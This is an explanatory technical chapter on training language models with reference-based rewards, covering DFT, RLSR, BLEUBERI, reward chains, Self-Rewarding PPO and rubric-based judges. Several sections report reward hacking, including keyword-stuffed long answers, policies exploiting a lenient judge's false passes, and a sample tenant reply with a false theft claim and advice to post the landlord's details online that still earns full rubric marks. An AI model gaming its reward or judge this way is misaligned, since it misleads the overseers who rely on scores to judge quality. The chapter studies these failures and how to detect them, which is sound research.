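Rewards based on people's preferences can teach a model to flatter, pad its answers or bluff. A developer who has already paid for exemplars can instead use a reference-based reward, in which a program scores each of the model's answers by how close it is to the exemplar. Nobody has to compare answers, and the model has no rater to flatter, but closeness is hard to measure.

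### SFT as reinforcement for an exact match

SFT and reinforcement look like different kinds of training, but a short derivation connects them. In reinforcement learning, the model samples answers and the update, called the policy gradient, averages over them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The term $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the change to the parameters that makes answer $y$ more probable, and the reward sets the size of that change.

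Now give the exemplar $y^*$ a reward of 1 and every other answer 0, and divide the reward by the answer's probability. Averaging weights each answer by that same probability, so the two cancel:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the SFT update. If the exemplar has a probability of one in 1,000, a model that sampled its answers would write it once in 1,000 tries on average and receive a reward of 1,000, for an average reward of 1 per try. SFT produces the same average without waiting for the model to sample the exemplar. That wait would usually be impractically long. At the typical token probability of 13.7% that Thinking Machines' model started from, a 100-token exemplar has a probability of about $10^{-86}$.

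Seen this way, SFT rewards only an exact match with the exemplar. A reply to the tenant that changes one word gets no reward, just like the leaflet full of exclamation marks. The reward for an exact match also grows as the exemplar becomes less probable under the model.

### Reward rectification

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, blame the division by probability for much of SFT's weakness on unfamiliar problems. Their remedy, which they call reward rectification, multiplies the loss by the probability again, so that every exemplar earns a reward of exactly 1. The resulting method is dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), and its loss is

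$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the exemplar's token at position $t$, and $\text{sg}$ means that training treats the multiplier as a fixed number. It takes one changed line of code.

The effect is clearest in the exemplar that begins "Write to him". SFT raises a token's score in proportion to $1-p$, and DFT raises it in proportion to $p(1-p)$. The last row adds the crucial word from "You can't stop paying rent".

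| Exemplar token | Probability | Push in SFT | Push in DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| to | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| him | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| can't | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

DFT makes its smallest correction at "him", the harmless choice of wording that SFT corrects most. Its correction at "can't" is almost three times as large. But if the model had given "can't" a probability of only 0.1, DFT would barely have corrected this dangerous mistake.

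Wu and colleagues trained five base models on 100,000 worked maths solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a public collection in which language models rewrote or generated many of the solutions. All five models scored higher on average after DFT than after SFT. The smallest Qwen maths model averaged 15.9% on five tests before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. On one set of olympiad problems, SFT lowered this model's score from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%. DFT also did better than SFT at programming, where models wrote the training answers.

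The order reversed on factual questions, where SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6% and DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Multiplying by the model's own confidence reinforces outputs that were already likely, which helps when the model has the skill but hurts when it lacks the fact. DFT may also hurt tone. After DFT, the exemplar tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". Small words and punctuation make up much of the difference between "Send a demand letter!" and "You could ask him in writing", but none of the tests measured tone.

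The derivation also explains less of the method's success than it seems to. It applies to the probability of a whole answer, but when Wu and colleagues weighted whole answers by their probability, the small Qwen model scored 15.8%, slightly below its score before training. Whole-answer probabilities are so tiny that the loss almost vanishes. Only the token-by-token version worked well, and the best justification for it is that experimental result.

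### Giving credit for near misses

DFT keeps the all-or-nothing reward. The other change a developer can make is to let the model write its own answers, drop the division, and replace the exact match with a graded similarity $s(y, y^*)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\,s(y,y^*)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

A paraphrase of the exemplar now earns most of the reward, and the model practises on text that it wrote itself.

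Many of these methods use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simpler relative of PPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer's reward counts only relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four replies to the tenant score 0.80, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.70, the first gets $A = 1.41$, the last gets $-1.41$ and the middle two get zero. Training makes the first more probable and the last less probable. Scores of 0.7505, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.7495 would give the same values, so when answers are nearly tied, a meaningless difference in similarity can affect training as much as a meaningful one.

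Unlike a reward based on comparisons, a similarity reward also gives its top score to a copy of the exemplar, so an answer that improves on the exemplar scores lower for being different. The method therefore suits a developer who is confident that the exemplars are better than the model's answers.

### RLSR and closeness in meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, use the angle between two such lists as the reward:

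$$r(y, y^*) = \frac{E(y) \cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y)\rVert\,\lVert E(y^*)\rVert}$$

where $E$ is the embedding. This quantity, the cosine similarity, is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

For each prompt the model writes eight answers, and a light KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, limits its drift. Wang and colleagues also deduct 1 from an answer's reward when its longest repeated stretch exceeds both 100 characters and a tenth of the reference answer's length. Repeating a 120-character sentence therefore triggers the deduction if the reference is 500 characters long, but not if it is 2,000. Training was stable without this rule, so it was mainly a precaution.

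They tested two embedding models. The small one has 33 million parameters and reads only the first 512 tokens of an answer, so nothing after that point affects the reward. The large one has 8 billion parameters and can read the whole answer.

The paper calls the reference answers "human-labeled", but people probably wrote only a minority of them. The researchers drew 100,000 examples from each of two datasets, Tülu 3's and Infinity Instruct. Other models generated most of Tülu 3's data. The full title of *Infinity Instruct* (2025) refers to "instruction selection and synthesis", and a sister dataset, which *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025) documents, also relies on synthesised examples. RLSR's best-known figures come from Infinity Instruct, so they mostly concern closeness to text that people didn't write.

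These are the win rates on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length, after training on Infinity Instruct:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 8.98% | 5.97% |
| SFT | 14.92% | 21.01% | 37.10% |
| RLSR, small embedding model | 11.17% | 26.34% | 35.94% |
| RLSR, large embedding model | 10.83% | 30.36% | 42.21% |
| SFT, then RLSR, small embedding model | 24.70% | 30.73% | 45.28% |
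| SFT, then RLSR, large embedding model | 30.51% | 31.85% | 46.53% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the length-adjusted win rates in the middle column, which are 21.01% for SFT, 26.34% for RLSR and 30.73% for SFT followed by RLSR. Nearly all of the gain from adding SFT before RLSR comes from the length adjustment. Without it, the win rates are 19.56%, 22.57% and 22.64%, so adding SFT mostly produced shorter answers of about the same appeal.

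With Llama, RLSR alone did worse than SFT. Before any training, Llama's answers averaged over 26,000 characters, and reinforcement learning has little to select from when a model seldom writes a usable reply. SFT followed by RLSR with the large embedding model scored twice as high as SFT alone.

SFT's largest advantage was on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format. With Tülu 3's training data, Llama's score rose from 18.0% to 20.6% after RLSR, 58.4% after SFT, and 62.7% after SFT followed by RLSR. An embedding mostly reflects what a text is about, so RLSR may reward an answer that ignores a request for three bullet points almost as much as one that follows it. SFT also did better on the HumanEval programming test, where Qwen 7B trained on the same data scored 65.2% with SFT and 56.7% with RLSR, which was no improvement on the base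 model.

Untrained Llama sometimes scored highest. On one set of competition maths problems, it scored 14.0%, compared with 13.8% after RLSR and 10.1% after SFT. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, the scores were 33.0%, 32.7% and 23.1%. RLSR's main benefit on such tests was that it lowered scores less than SFT did. By the researchers' count, RLSR with the small embedding model beat SFT in 78 of 108 comparisons across 18 tests, but some of those wins were cases where both methods lowered the score.

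The comparison may also have been slightly unfair to SFT. The researchers tuned RLSR's learning rate for each family of models but used a single, fairly high rate for all the SFT runs, and they used different training software for the two methods. RLSR also needs more computation, because the model has to write eight answers to every prompt.

One refinement deals with the fact that almost any answer about deposits will be somewhat similar to the exemplar. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) gives no reward below a threshold $\tau$ and rescales the rest:

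$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le \tau \\ \dfrac{s-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } s > \tau \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is roughly the similarity the model reaches after an initial round of fine-tuning, so an answer that is merely on topic gets no reward. With $\tau = 0.6$, similarities of 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9 become rewards of 0, 0.25 and 0.75.

### BLEUBERI and shared words

A much cruder measure is to count the words that an answer shares with the reference. BLEU, which researchers designed to grade machine translation, does this for single words and for runs of two, three and four words:

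$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the answer's $n$-word sequences that also appear in the reference, and $w_n$ is the weight for that length, normally a quarter. The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 for an answer at least as long as the reference and falls as the answer gets shorter. Without it, a reply that said only "I'd write to your landlord" would score perfectly against a reference that opens with those words.

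Researchers have long considered BLEU a poor measure for open-ended writing. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) checked it against about 900 choices that users had made between two chatbots' answers. With one reference from each of five strong models, the answer with the higher BLEU score matched the user's choice 74.2% of the time. The match rate was 76.7% for a good reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always picking the longer answer.

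The references had to be good. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, the figure was over 72%, but with one from a tiny Qwen model it was 60.9%, worse than picking the longer answer. The length of the references also mattered. Those from Gemini 2.5 Pro were about 4.5 times as long as the answers under test, and the figure was only 69.5%, probably because the many unmatched words obscured the useful differences. A developer should therefore compare the length of the exemplars with the length of the model's answers before using BLEU as a reward.

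Chang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts with reference answers from Tülu 3's data and trained on the 5,000 for which the base model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. People wrote 22,588 (45.2%) of the 50,000 reference answers, the highest share that any of these reward studies reports, and GPT-4 and other models wrote the rest. But 13,706 of the human answers came from FLAN, a collection of older language-processing tasks recast as instructions. Only No Robots and OpenAssistant contain answers that people wrote to show how a chatbot should reply, and together they make up about 18% of the 50,000.

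The scores below are averages over four tests of following instructions, graded by GPT-4.1 mini:

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | Not tested |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many updates as BLEUBERI | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcement with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
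| BLEUBERI | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

BLEUBERI performs almost as well as training with the reward model, even though it only counts matching words. On both Qwen models, it beats one pass of SFT but does worse than SFT with the same number of updates. SFT also takes less compute per update, because the model doesn't have to generate answers. The methods hardly differ on the Llama model, which had already gone through SFT on the whole pool.

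The choice of prompts mattered more than the choice of reward. In a smaller experiment with Qwen 7B, BLEUBERI averaged 45.3 after training on 1,000 hard prompts, 40.7 on random ones and 33.4 on easy ones. The score for easy prompts was lower than the starting model's. If every answer in a group already resembles the reference, the remaining differences are mostly noise.

Chang and colleagues also had two co-authors, who hadn't seen any outputs beforehand, compare 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen 7B. One judged the BLEU version better or tied 67.5% of the time, and the other 52.5%.

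BLEU can miss differences in tone, such as how an answer opens. After BLEUBERI training, the smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the larger one 27.1%, although under 1% of the references contained the word. The models trained with a reward model tended to open with "Sure!" instead. BLEU can't have taught the "Certainly!" habit directly, and Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a slight tendency from pretraining. BLEU did little to stop it, because one unmatched word in a 200-word answer lowers the single-word score by only about 0.5%.

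### When the false answer is closer

Suppose a visitor asks about opening days, and the exemplar is "The museum is closed on Mondays." Two of the model's answers are:

- The museum is open on Mondays.
- The museum is not open on Mondays.

The first is false, but five of its six words appear in the exemplar. The second is true, and matches on only five of seven. Longer runs of words don't help:

| Share of matching runs | "is open" (false) | "is not open" (true) |
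|---|---|---|
| One word | 5/6 | 5/7 |
| Two words | 3/5 | 3/6 |
| Three words | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Combined score | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The combined score applies the BLEU formula to runs of up to three words, because neither sentence shares a four-word run with the exemplar. If we add one to each count, a common way to avoid zeros, the calculation can include four-word runs, and the false sentence still scores higher. If these two answers made up a group, GRPO would make the false one more probable.

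An embedding model may not do better. "Open" and "closed" occur in similar sentences, so the model may put the false sentence very close to the exemplar. It may do the same with a sentence that gives a deadline of 30 days instead of 21.

Adding a second exemplar, "The museum is not open on Mondays," puts the true answer ahead of the false one, because the true answer now matches an exemplar perfectly and scores 1. But BLEU counts matches with any exemplar, and the new one contains the word "open," so the false answer's score also rises, from 0.50 to 0.74. Extra exemplars help most when they contain true wordings the model is likely to produce, but they can also contain words that raise the score of a false answer.

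These sentences are a worst case. In ordinary answers, correct names and numbers add matches with the human-written answer. When Chang and colleagues ran an automatic fact-checker on long answers from versions of Qwen 7B, the BLEU-trained version was more accurate than the SFT and reward-model versions on two sets of questions, and about as accurate as the reward-model version on a third. A similarity reward can therefore improve average accuracy even though it can also reward a particular answer that reverses a fact.

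Before training, a developer can test whether the similarity reward favors matching wording over correct facts. For each of a hundred exemplars, someone writes an accurate paraphrase and a copy with one crucial fact reversed, and a program scores both for similarity to the exemplar. If the reversed copies often score higher, the reward needs a separate check on facts.

### The reward chain

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, compare only the parts of an answer that seem to matter. A language model reads the reference, lists the points that a good answer must cover, and picks short keywords for each. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference. A program then finds the keywords in a new answer and measures how well their order matches:

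$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{length of the longest shared sequence}}{\text{length of the longer keyword list}}$$

where $M$ is the number of points. For the tenant, one point might be to gather evidence, with the keywords "lease" and "photos". A reply that mentions both once, in that order, scores 1 on that point. One that repeats the pair scores 2/4, because its list is twice as long, so padding doesn't pay. One that mentions the photos first scores 1/2, although the advice is just as good.

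The language model also writes small programs that check style, such as whether the answer stays under a length limit or uses headings, and gives each program a weight. The final reward is the average of the content and style scores. With three references for each prompt, the best match among them sets the score for each point.

GPT-4o mini wrote all the references in the main experiments, and it also chose the keywords and wrote the style checks. The scores are averages over five tests of open-ended instructions:

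| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| SFT, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| BLEU reward | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Reward chain | 31.1 | 39.8 |

The BLEU reward scores 2.9 and 4.7 points lower than SFT on the same prompts. This and BLEUBERI's result for equal numbers of updates are good reason not to expect rewarding word overlap to beat imitation. The reward chain, trained on 10,000 prompts, narrowly beats SFT trained on 100,000. It used three references per prompt, but with only one it still averaged 30.7 on the smaller model.

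When Jiang and colleagues replaced the ordered comparison with the share of keywords present, the smaller model's average fell from 31.1 to 17.8. The model had learned to write extremely long answers that mentioned as many keywords as possible. This is reward hacking, and a chart of answer length during training would reveal it early. The choice of keywords also mattered. With random keywords, the average was 27.0, about the same as SFT.

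The reward chain only partly solves the museum problem. If the keywords are "closed" and "Mondays", the only keyword in either the false answer or the true one is "Mondays", so both score 1/2. This removes the false answer's advantage but doesn't make the true answer score higher.

Tone is another gap. The style checks cover things a short program can measure, and Jiang and colleagues say the content score captures tone implicitly. That seems doubtful in the tenant's case, because a brusque reply and a kind one could contain the same keywords in the same order, at the same length and without bullet points.

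### Self-Rewarding PPO

The methods so far need an exemplar for every prompt. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, get around this by measuring what SFT changed. They first train a base model on exemplars, then reward new answers by how much more probable SFT made them:

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

The reward is negative for a continuation of the tenant's forum post, which became less probable during SFT, and positive for a reply that opens by suggesting an action, which became more probable. The formula works on any prompt, including one that no writer has answered, so a developer could pay for a few thousand good exemplars and then train on many more prompts.

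In effect, reinforcement pushes the model further in the direction that SFT already took it. Suppose 50% of the base model's answers open with something to do and SFT raises this to 60%, so the odds go from 1 to 1.5. If rewards differ only because of this habit and the KL penalty is anchored to the SFT model, the ideal policy of Rafailov and colleagues opens this way 77% of the time with a penalty weight of 0.5, and 92% with a weight of 0.2. Zhang and colleagues used both weights, but with very small learning rates, so their models would have moved less. The same arithmetic applies to bad habits, so if a few writers opened with sympathy, this reward would exaggerate that too.

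For SFT, Zhang and colleagues used the 326,000-example Tülu 2 collection, which mixes human-written and model-written answers. They took the prompts for reinforcement learning from a different dataset. With Mistral 7B, the average over four kinds of test rose from 30.0 after SFT to 32.4 after reinforcement learning. Six passes of SFT instead of two lowered the average to 24.2, so the gain didn't come simply from more training. They also tried SPIN, an earlier method that uses DPO and averaged 28.3. SPIN assumes the exemplar is always better than the model's own answer, which is bound to fail once the model's answers start to match the exemplars in quality.

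With Llama 3 8B, accuracy on IFEval rose from 28.4% to 41.5% by the more lenient of two measures. Accuracy on hard science questions answered with written reasoning fell from 25.7% to 18.3%. Guessing would get about 25%, so some answers may have been marked wrong because of their format.

In another version, GPT-4 wrote 9,000 extra exemplars for prompts from the reinforcement dataset. Mistral's raw win rate on AlpacaEval then rose from 16.2% to 21.2% during reinforcement, but its length-adjusted win rate fell from 22.6% to 21.7%. Llama's results followed the same pattern, so the raw gains probably came mostly from longer answers.

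Length had already caused trouble during development, when Zhang and colleagues first gave the reward token by token. Nearly every token received a positive reward, so the model wrote longer and longer answers. They report that the growth stopped when they gave the whole reward at the end of the answer instead. But the logarithm for a whole answer is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so the total is the same either way. If the average token adds 0.02, another 100 tokens still add 2. The change affects which tokens get credit during training, but leaves some incentive to write longer answers. Developers who use this reward should monitor average answer length throughout training.

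### Using references that people wrote

None of these experiments used only exemplars that people had written for a chatbot, and human-written references could work differently. Xu and Malkin's survey suggests that people's answers vary more than a chatbot's. A single human exemplar is therefore harder to predict, and a good reply may differ greatly from it simply because another person would have worded it differently.

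The closest available comparison is from BLEUBERI, where Qwen 7B averaged 45.3 with Tülu 3's partly human-written references and 44.2 when Chang and colleagues added references from four strong models. The human-written references evidently did no great harm, but the experiment can't separate the effect of human writing from the effects of other differences between the sets.

A developer with human exemplars can run a more direct test. Two writers independently answer the same hundred prompts, and a program scores each answer against the other writer's. A third person then writes replies that use the right vocabulary but give bad advice. If the bad replies score as high as the second writer's good ones, the reward doesn't separate good answers from ones that are merely on topic, and training on it would waste the exemplars.

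When a prompt has several exemplars, the method of combining the similarity scores affects what advice the model learns to give. Suppose one housing adviser recommends a letter and another recommends an advice service. A clear reply that recommends only the letter has a similarity of 0.95 to the first exemplar and 0.60 to the second, while a reply that squeezes in both has 0.80 to each. Averaging gives the clear reply 0.775 and the other 0.80, so training would teach the model to hedge. Taking the higher similarity gives them 0.95 and 0.80, so training would favour the clear reply.

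## Rewarding answers with rubrics and judges built from exemplars

Unlike a similarity score, a language model acting as a judge may recognise an answer that improves on the exemplar. An expert or a model can turn the exemplar into a rubric, and the judge then checks new answers against each criterion. Alternatively, the judge can compare a new answer with the exemplar directly and decide which is better.

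### A rubric for the deposit question

The exemplar for the tenant suggests a letter, lists evidence to look for, gives no legal deadline and asks where she lives. Suppose a housing adviser turns it into five weighted criteria, and the model then writes two answers. This is answer A:

> You could write to him and ask what he deducted and why. How long he has to return the deposit depends on where the home was. Which state or country was it in?

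And this is answer B:

> He has 30 days to return your deposit. Write to him and ask for a list of deductions, then find your lease and your move-out photos in case you go to court.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests asking the landlord in writing what he deducted | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives no legal deadline before learning the location | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Asks where the home was | 0.7 | Yes | No |
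| Suggests finding the lease and the move-out photos | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Explains that the rules depend on location | 0.3 | Yes | No |

The reward is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Answer A scores 2.9/3.6, or 0.81, and answer B scores 1.7/3.6, or 0.47. Neither has to share any wording with the exemplar, and a reply that did all five things more clearly than the exemplar would get full marks.

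So would this one:

> You could write to him, demand a list of deductions, and tell him that keeping a deposit without a court order is theft. You could also find your lease and move-out photos, then post them online with his name and phone number. The rules depend on location, so which state or country was the home in?

It makes a false legal claim and gives advice that could get the tenant into trouble, yet it scores 1.0 and beats answer A. The adviser would never have written it, but the exemplar doesn't show that, because it is much easier to list what an exemplar contains than what its writer knew to leave out. A sixth criterion that penalizes accusing the landlord of a crime would lower this answer's score, but the policy might then learn to exploit another gap in the rubric.

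### Rubrics as Rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. The researchers gave a language model each question with a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. The model labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The tenant's rubric uses the same weights.

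The published samples show how much a rubric depends on the reference answer it is built from. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The reference answer gives 780 units as the full correction but about 150 as the initial dose, and the rubric lists both the formula and the 150 as essential. If the reference answer had given the wrong dose, training would have rewarded that dose.

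In another sample, the reference is one sentence saying that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The model still wrote seven criteria, so most of them can't have come from the reference. One requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", a word in the question that seems to be a garbled form of "emulsifiers". An answer that said no such substance exists would lose marks.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with GRPO, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, the judge checked each criterion separately and a program added up the weights. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked better overall, but makes it harder to see why an answer got its score.

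They compared these versions with three simpler rewards: an unaided mark from 1 to 10 from the judge, the same mark given with the reference in view, and a fixed list of generic criteria used for every question. The generic list did poorly because it didn't cover what a good answer to each question required. Question-specific rubrics improved on the unaided mark by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Their advantage over the mark given with the reference in view was small but consistent.

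A further experiment trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark, unaided | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with the reference | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without the reference | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, from the reference | 35.9% |

Showing the judge the reference raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2. A developer who has exemplars can therefore get much of this gain without writing any criteria. SFT came last, but HealthBench scores answers against rubrics, and doctors' unaided answers also scored badly on it.

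GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit this judge's errors in training could have scored higher on the test without giving better answers. The improvement on GPQA-Diamond is more trustworthy because those questions have known answers, but it is much smaller.

Removing the Pitfall criteria made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because predicting which mistakes another model will make is hard for a model. Confusing wording may also have contributed. A satisfied Pitfall criterion counted in the answer's favour, but the one in the bicarbonate sample begins "Does not mention the risks", so a judge that took it literally would reward the omission. The judge's prompt in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) avoids this by stating that negative-weight criteria describe undesirable behaviour and that the judge must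 return "true" when the behaviour is present.

Separate criteria can also show which part of an answer failed. GRPO normally gives every token in an answer the same weight, so it makes answer B's good advice about the lease less probable along with its invented deadline. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, traced failed criteria to their likely source. When an answer scored below its group's average, they tripled the weight of the tokens directly at fault. Their model's average pass rate on one test was 41.25%, 14.4 percentage points above SFT, though other parts of the method contributed. The model was writing web applications, where faults are easier to locate than in advice to a tenant.

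### Judges that give too much credit

Several of the same researchers at Scale AI later published the most detailed criticism of rubric rewards, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that could already follow instructions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini, the judge from *Rubrics as Rewards*) or a strong one. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the judges' verdicts but did not influence training.

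Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and its errors were mostly passing criteria that should have failed. In science, it wrongly passed 19.8% of criteria and wrongly failed 4.4%.

The policy learned to exploit the weak judge's leniency. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the medical criteria that the weak judge had just begun to pass. All three panel members rejected 39% of these passes, by weight, early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

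The researchers sorted 53,447 undeserved passes into three types of mistake, each of which accounted for roughly a third. All three could easily happen with the tenant's rubric:

- The answer mentions the lease but not the photos, and the judge passes the criterion that requires both.
- The answer explains that the rules vary by state, and the judge treats this as asking where the home was.
- The answer suggests talking to the landlord, and the judge accepts this as asking in writing.

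The strong judge made the same types of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as often. A rubric writer can prevent many mistakes of the first type by giving the lease and the photos separate criteria. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls credit for something that isn't in the answer "vacuous credit" and addresses it by revising the criteria and their weights during training.

Running a panel of leading models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that needs only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how probable those answers were with and without the rubric:

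$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy is writing without the rubric much as it would with the rubric in view. In all four of their main training runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. The weak judge's own scores were still rising after the panel's had peaked, so they gave no warning to stop.

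Not every flaw in a judge leads to reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed for planting known biases in a judge and observing how they affect training. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such research, policies exploited only six of the eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps. They took longer to find biases that were less related to the task. An auditing program that had no information about the judge flagged all six runs with reward hacking.

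Using several judges may help too. *Judging the Judges* (2026) kept the rubric fixed and found that the choice of judge still affected the trained policy. It proposes a reward based on several judges that accounts for their disagreement.

### What the rubric leaves out

Even a more accurate judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. After training with the strong judge on medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the model's answers from before and after training. The three judges preferred the later answers on 85.8% of prompts when they were shown the rubric, but preferred the earlier ones on 78.4% when they weren't.

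Without the rubric, the trained model's scores on seven-point scales rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 2.91 for concision, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality.

The rubrics probably explain this, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded answers for including something and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding a fault. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics have a milder imbalance, with 76.1% of their weight on inclusion.

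These figures don't prove that the imbalance caused the decline, because nobody trained a second model on rebalanced rubrics. The panel also consisted entirely of models. But automated judges usually favour longer answers, so this panel's preference for the untrained model's shorter answers is fairly strong evidence that something went wrong.

The result also changes how to read *Rubrics as Rewards*. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, with the strong judge, HealthBench scores rose while the panel, judging without rubrics, came to prefer the untrained model. A higher score on a rubric-based test is therefore weak evidence that people would like the answers more.

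One remedy is to give less weight to easy points. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a method from exam design that accounts for each question's difficulty. The median answer was 10.6% to 47.9% shorter than after ordinary rubric training, depending on the model.

A developer can also keep adding to the rubric during training. After a few hundred training steps, a housing adviser could read the highest-scoring answers and write a criterion for each new fault. Training could then resume from a checkpoint saved before those faults appeared. The adviser should also compare some old and new answers without seeing the rubric, to catch faults it doesn't cover.

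### Comparing an answer with the exemplar

A judge that compares a new answer directly with the exemplar isn't limited to written criteria, so it could reject the answer that accuses the landlord of theft even if no criterion rules that out. If the new answer is a copy of the exemplar, the comparison only gives a tie.

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that high-quality references made model judges more accurate on five datasets. Training with these judges gave results comparable to training with a reward model.

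In *R²-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a judge compared each piece of writing with a reference, using a rubric as a guide. The reward was 1 if the new answer was better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it was worse. The model, Qwen3-8B, scored 71.84 on a writing test before this training. The researchers compared two kinds of reward, each with two training algorithms:

| Reward | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
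| Judge's rating of the answer alone | 75.20 | 73.42 |
| Judge's comparison with a reference | 77.87 | 78.42 |

Comparing answers with a reference did better with both algorithms, though the rubric may have contributed to the improvement. Only three experts checked the judging. They reviewed the scores and reasons that model judges had given for 100 answers, and agreed with 90.3% of them. The experts saw each verdict before giving their own opinion, which makes agreement more likely, and they did not check comparisons with a reference, only rubric scores.

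The exemplar also has to be one the model can sometimes match or beat. If the model beats it once in 100 tries and never ties, a group of 16 answers will contain no winner 85% of the time ($0.99^{16}$). Every answer in such a group gets zero, so GRPO gets no training signal from it. A group in which every answer wins provides no signal either. Liu and colleagues chose prompts on which the reference was far ahead of another model's answer, which leaves room to improve but makes groups without a winner more likely.

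In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used weaker references to train a companion chatbot based on Qwen3-32B. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write replies to emotional conversations and kept ones rated only 3 out of 5. They discarded prompts on which their model already won easily. The empathy part of the reward was 1 when their judge rated the new reply more suitable than the reference, and 0 otherwise.

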